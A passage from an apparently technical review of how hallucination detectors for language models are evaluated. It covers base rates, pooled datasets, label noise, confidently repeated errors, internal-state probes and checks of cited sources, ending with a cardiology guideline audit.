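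These word counts cover only the question and passage. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found only weak correlations between self-ratings and the length of the prompt or response. The ratings still helped predict failure after the researchers controlled for length, and ratings of effort helped most. If a detector beats chance but not a length-only baseline, there is no comparable evidence that it is finding errors.

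### Changed base rates

Even without shortcuts, the components can change while the detector stays the same. The table below starts with the 100-answer detector from the earlier sections after ideal recalibration, which gives it scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.12. Each row changes one thing about the test set.

| Test set | Share labelled wrong | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
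|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 0 | 0.037 | 0.210 | 0.173 | 0.743 |
| Fewer errors | 3% | 0.071 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.743 |
| More errors | 74% | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.292 | 0.743 |
| 10% of labels reversed at random | 34% | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.224 | 0.204 | 0.682 |
| Labeller shares the detector's false alarms | 38% | 0.032 | 0.111 | 0.236 | 0.157 | 0.852 |

The second and third rows assume that wrong and right answers each keep the same spread of scores, as in the earlier example with 3% of answers wrong. The perfectly calibrated detector then becomes badly miscalibrated. With 3% of answers wrong, its Brier score is better than before but still more than three times the constant forecast's score of 0.029.

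Under the same assumption, the user can correct the scores without labelling each answer. If the base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$, the corrected score $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

If the base rate falls from 30% to 3%, this adjustment lowers the score of 0.6 to about 0.10, which matches the new error rate in that group. The user still has to estimate the new base rate, and the assumption fails if the new errors are of a different kind.

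*HalluScan* shows that a detection threshold's F1 score can fall sharply on a dataset with few wrong answers. The benchmark used F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, to measure how well thresholds transfer between datasets. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and only 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. Thresholds from the first two datasets gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on those datasets but only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, where flagging every answer would have given 0.05.

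### Pooled datasets

Pooling datasets with different error rates can make a detector appear to discriminate even when it can't distinguish any two answers from the same dataset. A detector that ignored the answers in *HalluScan* and scored each one with its dataset's error rate would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each dataset but 0.91 over all 600 answers, above the 0.688 of the benchmark's best detector.

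The uncertainty component averages 0.094 within the three datasets but is 0.246 when they are pooled. The difference, 0.152, is the variance in error rates between datasets, and it equals the discrimination component of a detector that scores answers only by which dataset they came from.

The self-ratings have a similar problem because Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled their tasks. GPT 5.2 mini got 74% of the causal reasoning questions right but only 13% of the very difficult mathematics questions. Suppose every question were scored with the model's average accuracy on its task. Across the nine hard tasks for which the paper lists accuracy, that score would have a discrimination component of about 0.074. On the full hard set, the discrimination component was 0.070 for the model's effort rating and 0.043 for its confidence.

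Those figures don't show how well the ratings identify individual errors. The ratings probably help somewhat, since effort, ability and understanding largely remained useful after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of task difficulty. Splitting the results within each task would show how much they help.

Pooling datasets can also hide discrimination. After flipping, the retrieval detector in *HalluScan* had an AUROC of 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.61 on Natural Questions, but 0.454 on the pooled answers. This can happen when scores are higher on a dataset where errors are rare.

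Which method did best also depended on how the results were combined. On the pooled data, the models' ratings of their own answers did best, with an AUROC of 0.688 compared with 0.638 for agreement between samples. Averaging the AUROCs for each combination of model and dataset put agreement ahead, with 0.686 compared with 0.627 for the models' ratings. But that average gives considerable weight to ARC-Challenge, where the models made only five errors in total.

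### Wrong labels

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes are related to the detector's scores. If a labeller reverses each label at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a group with a true error rate of $c$ appears to have a rate of

$$c' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon.$$

Reversing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels moves all the group error rates closer together and multiplies the discrimination component by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Reversing 10% of the labels therefore removes 36% of the discrimination, as in the fourth row of the table, and makes a calibrated detector look slightly miscalibrated.

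Mistakes that the labeller and the detector share raise measured discrimination instead. In the last row, the labeller marks all 20 answers in the highest-scoring group as wrong, although 8 are right. The discrimination component triples and AUROC rises from 0.743 to 0.852, even though the detector hasn't changed. Miscalibration rises too, because the group's score of 0.6 now looks too low. Recalibrating on these labels would raise that score to 1, treating 8 correct answers as certain to be wrong.

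A labeller that marks nearly everything as wrong leaves almost no uncertainty for a detector to explain. In Valjakka and colleagues' labelling study, the base rate of errors was 51% with human labels and 99% with one set of automatic labels, so the uncertainty component falls from 0.25 to 0.01. No detector's discrimination component can exceed 0.01 on those automatic labels, however well the detector identifies the errors that the human found.

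Automatic labels may also contribute to the contrast in *PARALLAX* between HaluBench, which a judge model labelled, and RAGTruth, which human experts labelled. A probe trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's biases as well as the signs of real errors, and learning either can raise its score when the same judge labelled the test set. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate this effect. Having people label a sample of the HaluBench answers would test for the effect directly.

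## Studies of errors that models repeat with confidence

Models give some wrong answers every time a user asks the question. Confidence and consistency signals have trouble detecting these errors because both depend on the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.99, its confidence is high and ten random samples will all agree on that answer about 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

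### Why repeated errors lower discrimination

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times. A simple consistency detector gives a low score to answers that never change and a high score to the rest.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 56 | 12 | 18% |
| Answers vary | 14 | 18 | 56% |

The detector's AUROC of 0.70 is a weighted average of 0.90 for the 18 errors that vary and 0.40 for the 12 repeated errors. The result for repeated errors is worse than chance because 14 of the right answers vary, so the detector rates them as riskier than any repeated error.

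Recalibration would change the low score to 0.18, but the 12 repeated errors would still have the same score as 56 right answers, so the discrimination component would stay at 0.032. If another signal identified those 12 errors, the component would rise to 0.131. Some of this difference may be grouping loss.

Several studies have found this pattern in real detectors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B produced identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on the SQuAD question set. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. That would give a consistency detector more variation to measure, but it wouldn't help detect errors the model makes without being uncertain.

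Common misconceptions are a likely source of the errors that models repeat with confidence. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of the model's internal states.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that average scores from detectors such as perplexity differed much more clearly between answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed and answers that didn't than between right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods and found that detectors gave higher scores to replies that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. A test set that counts "I'm not sure" as an error can therefore make a detector look better at finding confident errors than it is.

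### How much harder repeated errors are to detect

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's main answer with 15 random samples. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, which they tested with an entailment check in both directions. For each of four models and two datasets, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones.

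| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The drop for semantic entropy is largely due to how the test set is defined, since it contains only errors on which the samples agree. The drop for the probe is more informative because a probe doesn't compare samples.

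Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of all errors. All nine are older open models, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to define repeated errors independently of the signal they were testing. They drew three answers per question from four models on three datasets, and counted an error when none of the three contained the reference answer. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, while the reference answer is football.

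Disagreement between the three answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghost errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering errors. Darshan and colleagues recognize that this comparison is circular because the disagreement score is almost perfectly correlated with the measure that defines the groups, so they kept the groups fixed and tried other signals.

| Signal | AUROC for Flickering minus AUROC for Ghost |
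|---|---|
| Disagreement between short answers | 0.35–0.46 |
| Difference in wording between full responses | 0.13–0.29 |
| Difference in meaning between full responses | 0.08–0.26 |
| Features of a single response (two models) | 0.04–0.16 |

The wording and meaning signals still compare the same three samples that define the groups. For LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues also drew 18 samples for each of 50 questions per dataset, using nine to define the groups and the other nine to score them. The gap in wording was 0.31 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 0.14 on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from two articles) and 0.07 on PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame). The gap in meaning on PopQA shrank to 0.02. The scores still aren't fully independent of the grouping, because an answer that dominates one set of nine samples will usually dominate the other.

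The single-response test is stricter. Darshan and colleagues studied LLaDA and Dream, diffusion language models that start with hidden tokens and fill them in over many steps. They recorded when each answer token became fixed and how confident the model was at that point, then trained a classifier on these features. Ghost errors were harder to detect by 0.09 to 0.12 for LLaDA and by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.16 for Dream, though only the largest of the Dream gaps was statistically significant.

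A gap of around 0.1 is therefore a better estimate than 0.4 of how much worse detectors that don't compare samples perform on repeated errors. The probes in Tan and colleagues' study lost a similar amount, 0.06 to 0.14. Repeated errors are still partly detectable, as the single-response classifier reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on Ghost errors.

### The four cells of DECK

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors into four cells, according to whether the model repeats the answer and whether the answer's tokens have high probability, and predicts which detectors will catch each kind. The two properties don't always occur together, since a model can repeat an answer with low token probabilities or give a different answer each time with high ones.

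| | Answers vary | Answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency signals and judge models | Entrenched: only an independent judge model |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three | Knotted: confidence signals and judge models |

The judge has to be independent because models with similar training data may share the same misconception.

Each cell depends on a threshold for consistency and another for confidence. Chauhan chooses each threshold to maximize Youden's J, the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. In the 100-answer example above, flagging every answer that varies gives a J of 18/30 − 14/70 = 0.4. Chauhan sets the thresholds separately for each model and dataset, using the labels of all 500 answers.

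The study compares 15 detectors across three models and four datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA, HaluEval and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. The table gives the best AUROC in each family of detectors for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Answers right | Consistency | Confidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 59% | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 80% | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
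| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 38% | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 70% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |
| SelfAware | Llama-3-8B | 7% | 0.587 | 0.502 | 0.578 |
| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 9% | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

On TriviaQA, every detector family did much worse on the two larger models. Chauhan attributes this to larger models making fewer uncertain errors, which leaves a larger share of Entrenched ones. This fits Tan and colleagues' counts, but wrong labels could also contribute. Chauhan marks an answer as wrong if it doesn't contain the reference text, so correct answers with different wording are counted as errors. These make up a larger share of the counted errors when a model makes few real ones. On PopQA,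 consistency detectors did better on the larger models, so the TriviaQA pattern doesn't hold on every dataset.

Some of DECK's predictions are true by definition. DECK defines an Entrenched error as one that neither the consistency threshold nor the confidence threshold flags, so both detectors must miss it. The definitions also mean that the two detectors can disagree only about Drift and Knotted errors. Chauhan acknowledges that this pattern of disagreement holds by construction and doesn't count it as independent evidence.

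The judge's scores provide an independent test because they aren't used to define the cells. If the judge and the consistency detector disagree about an Entrenched or Knotted error, the judge caught it and the consistency detector missed it. If they disagree about a Drift or Confabulation error, the consistency detector caught it and the judge missed it.

For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of these disagreements were about Entrenched or Knotted errors, as DECK predicts. But for GPT-4o on the same dataset, 70% were about Confabulation errors, so the judge was usually the one that failed. Chauhan treats this as support for DECK, arguing that consistency can't help with Confabulation, but DECK's grid lists consistency signals among the detectors that work for those errors.

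Chauhan's other independent test uses labels that come with the questions. DECK predicts that unanswerable questions and questions about famous subjects will produce Entrenched errors, HaluEval's adversarial questions will produce Entrenched or Knotted errors, and questions about obscure subjects will produce Confabulation. In all 12 combinations of model and label, the most common error type was one that DECK predicted.

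This test is weaker than it looks because Chauhan assigned cells to all answers, including correct ones. For example, 87% of Llama's answers about famous subjects were in the Entrenched cell, but correct answers about them tend to be confident and repeated too. Rerunning the test on wrong answers only would show whether DECK predicts the kind of error or just the model's accuracy on the subject.

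### Unanswerable questions and contradictory passages

On SelfAware, 13 of the 15 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 for GPT-4o. P(True) scored 0.331, compared with 0.675 on TriviaQA. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of detectors that use only a model's output. In Chauhan's account, the model confidently repeats an invented answer, and the judge lacks the information to detect the error. Chauhan recommends that the system decline such questions before it scores any answers.

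The near-chance results are clear, but the evidence that repetition explains them is weaker. Llama is the only model for which the study usefully measures repetition on SelfAware, and 62% of its answers fall in the Entrenched cell. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the chosen consistency detector gave every answer the same score, which put all the answers in the "repeat" column. Chauhan attributes only the Knotted share to this flaw, but the flaw affects the Entrenched share just as much.

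The results also depend on the grading. Chauhan counts a response to an unanswerable question as correct only if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". A response that explains the difficulty in other words counts as a fabrication. Each model gave only 36 to 60 correct responses under this rule, so the AUROCs are imprecise.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a different result for questions about things that don't exist. They combined these with factual questions from Wikipedia, and semantic entropy was the best detector they tested. They conclude that answers vary when a model lacks the relevant facts. So a model doesn't always repeat the same wrong answer to an unanswerable question.

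When the supplied passage contradicted itself, semantic entropy and perplexity performed no better than chance for the model Qwen2.5-7B, with AUROCs of 0.469 and 0.504 respectively. Detectors that also used attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, reached 0.68 to 0.72. Hajji and colleagues tuned a setting of these detectors on the same benchmarks, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new data.

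Internal states may also help with unanswerable questions, but the evidence is weak. Chauhan trained probes on Llama's TriviaQA answers and tested them on SelfAware. A probe of the final layer had an AUROC of 0.43, and a probe of an earlier layer had 0.63. After correction for testing four layers, the interval for the better probe was 0.51 to 0.73.

### Which confident errors a probe catches

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a dataset about company filings. To answer these questions, a model must find figures in text and tables and calculate a result. Wang then drew eight more answers to most of the questions and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. Depending on the model, between 5% and 19% of answers were confident and wrong.

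Agreement can't rank these confident answers, since all of them have the same score. The best confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62 among them, depending on the model. A linear probe of the model's internal states reached 0.70 to 0.77. Wang also sorted the confident errors into types:

- In a computation error, the model's reasoning includes the right figures but the result is wrong.
- In a sign error, the size is right but the sign is wrong, such as a rise reported as a fall.
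- In a selection error, the reasoning leaves out a figure that the calculation needs.
- In a scale error, the result is wrong by a power of ten.

| Type | Share of confident errors | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined confidence signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Scale | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |

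The probe's advantage is largest for computation and sign errors. It is smaller for selection errors, mainly because the confidence signals detect those better. This may be because choosing between several similar figures lowers the token probabilities, while a calculation with the wrong operation can have token probabilities as high as one with the right operation.

The probe's advantage was also smaller when the model was unsure. On unsure FinQA answers, the probe beat the best confidence signal by only 0.05 to 0.06. On TAT-QA, a dataset with shorter questions about annual reports, the combined confidence signals beat the probe on unsure answers for all three models. The probe was ahead by 0.06 to 0.12 on confident TAT-QA answers, but there were only 44 to 74 errors per model, and two of the three intervals included zero. Training the probe on one dataset and testing it on the other lowered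 its score by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually made it worse than the confidence signals.

In Wang's pilot test, a control probe of a model with random weights still had an AUROC of 0.625 over all answers, so surface features of the text explain part of the full probe's performance. Another control probe, which read the internal states before the model wrote anything, reached 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers, almost as high as the full probe. Much of the signal therefore reflects the model's tendency to get this kind of question wrong rather than a mistake in the particular answer.

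The probe can still help a reviewer decide what to check. A reviewer with time to check 20% of all answers would catch 40% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors by following the probe and 23% by using P(True). For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 26% and 7%.

### What a second model's internal states add

Different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each question and answer, and trained a probe on that model's internal states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

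$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}},$$

where they chose the weight $\lambda$ on validation data. For self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset. It raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 when they tested the probes on a different dataset. The gain on unfamiliar data matters more in practice, because users rarely have labelled errors that closely match their own questions.

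The second model can help because it has learned more facts or because it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested four models in this role on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on these errors.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
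| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With the 72-billion-parameter model, the best combination did not use the original model's states, so the gain came from replacing the original model's probe with a better one. The small Llama model's probe was worse than the original, but combining the two still improved the results, so the Llama probe must have provided some information that the original lacked.

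### Four regimes and their detectors

A model may repeat an error because it has learned something false, or because something in the question leads it away from a fact it has learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the right knowledge. *HACK* (2025) looks for such cases by checking that a model consistently answers direct prompts correctly, then trying equivalent prompts that might cause an error. Rephrasing a question may therefore expose errors that repeating it would miss.

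Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide errors into four regimes and match each one with a detector.

| Regime | What goes wrong | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model hasn't learned the fact | Consistency signals or probes; a source can supply the fact |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | Comparison with a reliable source |
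| Context distraction | Part of the prompt favours a wrong answer over a fact the model has learned | Keyword perturbation |
| Unstable inference | The reasoning changes between attempts | Consistency signals or probes |

Wrong knowledge and context distraction can both cause a model to repeat an error. Checking answers against a source is the most direct way to catch errors caused by wrong knowledge, although some errors pass the check.

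Tong and colleagues introduce keyword perturbation, a method for context distraction. In one example, the model has to say whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. A strong association between Clapton and the record label may have outweighed the clue about the All-Stars.

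The detector measures how much each keyword affects the model's preference between the two candidate answers. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements. Removing a misleading keyword often shifts the preference to the right answer if the original answer was wrong, while removing the main keyword supporting a right answer tends to leave no clear preference. A trained classifier turns these measurements into a score.

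The table compares this detector with others on Llama-3.1-8B. In ScientistQA, the model chooses which of two scientists fits a description. DROP questions combine reading with arithmetic, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Dataset | Errors from context distraction | AUROC, perturbation | AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | AUROC, best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts the model has learned | 57% | 0.910 | 0.593 | 0.730 |
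| ScientistQA, all questions | 35% | 0.794 | 0.580 | 0.657 |
| DROP | 57% | 0.919 | 0.765 | 0.869 |
| GSM8K | 47% | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA | 11% | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.873 |

The two ScientistQA rows fit the theory well, since perturbation works better where context distraction is more common. TriviaQA doesn't fit, because only 11% of its errors come from context distraction and 48% from wrong knowledge, yet perturbation has its highest AUROC there and beats the best source check (0.823). Tong and colleagues warn that they identified the regimes differently on each dataset, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. This weakens both TriviaQA as a counterexample and the support from DROP and GSM8K. A more direct test would compare the detectors separately on the errors in each regime.

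### The dependence on thresholds and models

An obvious objection to all these categories is that researchers create them by choosing cutoffs. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Whether this counts as a repeated error depends heavily on the study's rule:

| Study | Rule | Chance that the error qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Darshan and colleagues | At least 2 of 3 samples agree | 97% |
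| Wang | All 8 samples match the main answer | 43% |
| Tan and colleagues | All 15 samples match the main answer | 21% |

The results also depend on how answers are compared. When Darshan and colleagues grouped answers with an entailment check instead of by shared words, 15% to 47% of errors changed groups. The Ghost share of LLaDA's errors on PopQA fell from 65% to 20%. However, Flickering errors remained easier to detect from wording and meaning in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The difference in detectability is therefore much better established than the share of errors of each type.

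DECK's cells are similarly sensitive to the choice of thresholds. Chauhan chose the thresholds on part of the data and applied them to the rest. The same cell remained the largest in 11 of the 12 comparisons with outside labels, but the size of individual cells changed by up to 12 percentage points. With thresholds that maximized F1, the same cell remained the largest in only 4 of 12. Maximizing F1 is a poor choice here because it can favour flagging every answer when most answers are wrong.

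Tong and colleagues also use cutoffs to define their regimes. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, they estimate the probability that the model prefers the right answer in a separate test of the relevant knowledge. They label the error "wrong knowledge" if that probability is below 0.25 and "knowledge deficit" if it is from 0.25 to 0.75. If it is above 0.75, they use six new answers to the original question, and label the error "context distraction" if at least five are wrong and "unstable inference" if two to four are. They describe the labels as patterns of behaviour, not proven causes.

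Categories based on rephrasing depend on how many versions a researcher tries. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if the model confidently gets every tested version wrong, and a semantic illusion if at least one version produces the right answer. Trying more versions can move an error out of the confabulation group but never back in. In their tests, labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from 30. (Their confabulations are persistent errors, whereas DECK uses the same word for errors that vary.)

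Whether an error is Ghost or Flickering also depends on the model. Of 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, 181 were Ghost errors for LLaDA and Flickering errors for Dream, while the reverse was true for 17. Another 67 were Ghost errors for both. Asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. A list of one model's repeated errors is therefore a poor test set for another model's detector unless researchers sample the second model's answers and sort its errors too.

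## Experiments and audits on errors with a correct source

A source signal can catch errors that a model repeats with confidence, because a document's contents don't depend on the model's probabilities. But an answer can cite the right source and still be wrong. Suppose a model cites the European guideline on atrial fibrillation and says that a high-rate episode starts at 175 beats per minute. The guideline exists and covers the topic, but its threshold is 170.

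### Four questions about a source

A check of an answer's source can ask four different questions:

- Does the answer identify its source correctly?
- Does the source support the claim?
- Did the model use the source to produce the claim?
- Is the claim true?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate the second question from the third in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced it. Other papers often use "faithfulness" for support alone. The table shows how the four answers can differ.

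| Case | Source identified | Claim supported | Source used | Claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline gives 170 and the answer gives 175 | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| The model recalls that Berlin is Germany's capital, then cites a page that agrees | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model states a fact from document 1 but cites document 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model copies "Tokyo" as the capital of France from a false document | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

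Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) study the third case, citations that point to the wrong document, in *FACTUM*. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out similar errors in legal answers, where a model may invent a citation while its verdict follows the real authority, or cite a real authority that had no effect on the verdict.

A hallucination detector predicts whether the answer is wrong, so the fourth question determines the outcome. The other three provide evidence about the fourth, and how much depends on the kinds of error the model makes.

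### The limit on checking only the source's identity

Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers that misidentify their source. A detector that flags an answer only when its source is wrong catches the following share of errors:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{wrong}) = w\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{wrong, bad source}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{wrong, good source}).$$

The last probability is zero, because the detector passes every answer with a correctly identified source. The first is at most 1, so the detector can catch at most a share $w$ of the errors. It could catch more by also flagging some answers with correctly identified sources, but it has no information about which of those are wrong, so it would flag right and wrong ones at the same rate.

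Now let $f$ be the share of right answers that misidentify their source. The check gives only two scores, and if it makes no mistakes about sources, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w-f}{2}.$$

The case Dassen and colleagues describe, a true fact cited with the wrong document number, adds to $f$. If correct answers cite the wrong source as often as incorrect ones do, the check is no better than chance at finding errors.

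For example, suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and six of the wrong answers but none of the right ones misidentify their source. Then $w$ is 0.2 and the AUROC is 0.6. The discrimination component is 0.031, about 15% of the uncertainty component of 0.21. The other 94 answers all get the same score, so recalibration can't separate the 24 wrong ones from the 70 right ones.

The most basic version of this check tests only whether a cited link exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open, depending on the model. For 3% to 13% of the links, the Internet Archive also had no record of the page, so Rao and colleagues classify them as hallucinated, though a few may be real pages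 that the archive never saved.

These figures are shares of links, not of errors, so they can't be used as $w$. Models can also fix most broken links themselves. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its own links, the share that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. After a repair like that, nearly every remaining error has a working link, so a detector that tests links can catch almost none of them.

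### Reality monitoring

Ranjan and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether models can identify a source correctly while getting its content wrong. In their task, a model receives either two words and has to repeat the second, or one word and has to supply the second itself. It then classifies the second word as coming from the user or from itself, and rates its confidence in that answer from 1 to 6.

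They tested six models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In the first experiment, they asked about each word in the same message or a few messages later. In the second, they presented a block of 10 or 20 words before asking about the source of any of them. In half of the second experiment's runs, they told the model after each response whether it was right.

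In the immediate test, every model recognized all the words it had produced. Accuracy on the user's words ranged from 48% to 100%, and failing to repeat the word correctly was the strongest predictor of naming the wrong source. Checking the source would therefore have caught many of the misreported words.

The delayed test was different. The table shows how often models correctly attributed a word to the user, and the implied AUROC of a detector that flags a word when the model names the wrong source.

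| Delayed test | Right source, word repeated correctly | Right source, word misreported | AUROC for misreported words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 79.1% | 67.9% | 0.56 |
| With feedback | 53.4% | 58.8% | 0.47 |

Without feedback, the detector would miss 67.9% of the misreported words and flag 20.9% of the words that models repeated correctly. With feedback, it would be slightly worse than guessing. These figures pool all six models, so they partly reflect differences in how many words each model misreports.

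The 67.9% figure is also weak evidence that models remembered the source, because without feedback they said that the user had supplied about 62% of the words they had produced themselves. Most of the models, with the clear exception of Llama 3.3, were close to chance at telling the two sources apart and favoured "the user" as an answer.

The model's confidence ratings didn't make up for the weak source signal. Misreporting a word lowered confidence in the first experiment but had no detectable effect in the second. In the delayed test, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between right and wrong source judgements. However, the ratings were about the word's source, and a model asked directly whether it had repeated the word correctly might have shown more doubt.

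The task is much simpler than answering a question from documents. The words make no claim that could be true or false, and misreporting one is a copying error. Ranjan and colleagues tested six older open models from only two families, and didn't test retrieved passages. The experiment shows that source and content errors can occur separately, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real answers.

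### An audit of answers about cardiology guidelines

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this verifier three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines.

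The verifier flagged claims 606 times. The researchers checked every flag by hand and grouped repeats of the same claim, which left 160 distinct claims. A practising doctor confirmed that 59 were errors.

| Type of error | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numeric threshold | 25 | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
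| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Fabricated attribution | 6 | 10.2% |

A fabricated attribution cites a place in the guideline for something that isn't there. Of the 59 errors, only the six fabricated attributions have a wrong source, so $w$ is 10.2%. A detector that checks only the source's identity would miss the other 53. Even if it never flagged a correct answer, its AUROC couldn't exceed about 0.55.

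With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Even the six may be hard to catch, because an answer that cites a real section for the wrong content would pass a check that the section exists. The audit also found the 59 errors by following up the verifier's flags, so it underrepresents errors that the verifier tends to miss. When the doctor reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, five were wrong, and none was a fabrication. Two of the five were the 175-beat threshold from the start of this section.

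### The verifier's own errors

Comparing each claim with the guideline removes the 10.2% limit but introduces new mistakes. Fewer than half of the verifier's 606 flags were for real errors.

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| The verifier is wrong and the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8.3% |
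| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Repeating the check with different search methods helps somewhat to distinguish real errors from false alarms. Of the claims that the verifier flagged with all four methods, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those it flagged with only one. The number of methods that flagged a claim, used as a score, separates real errors from false alarms with an AUROC of about 0.65.

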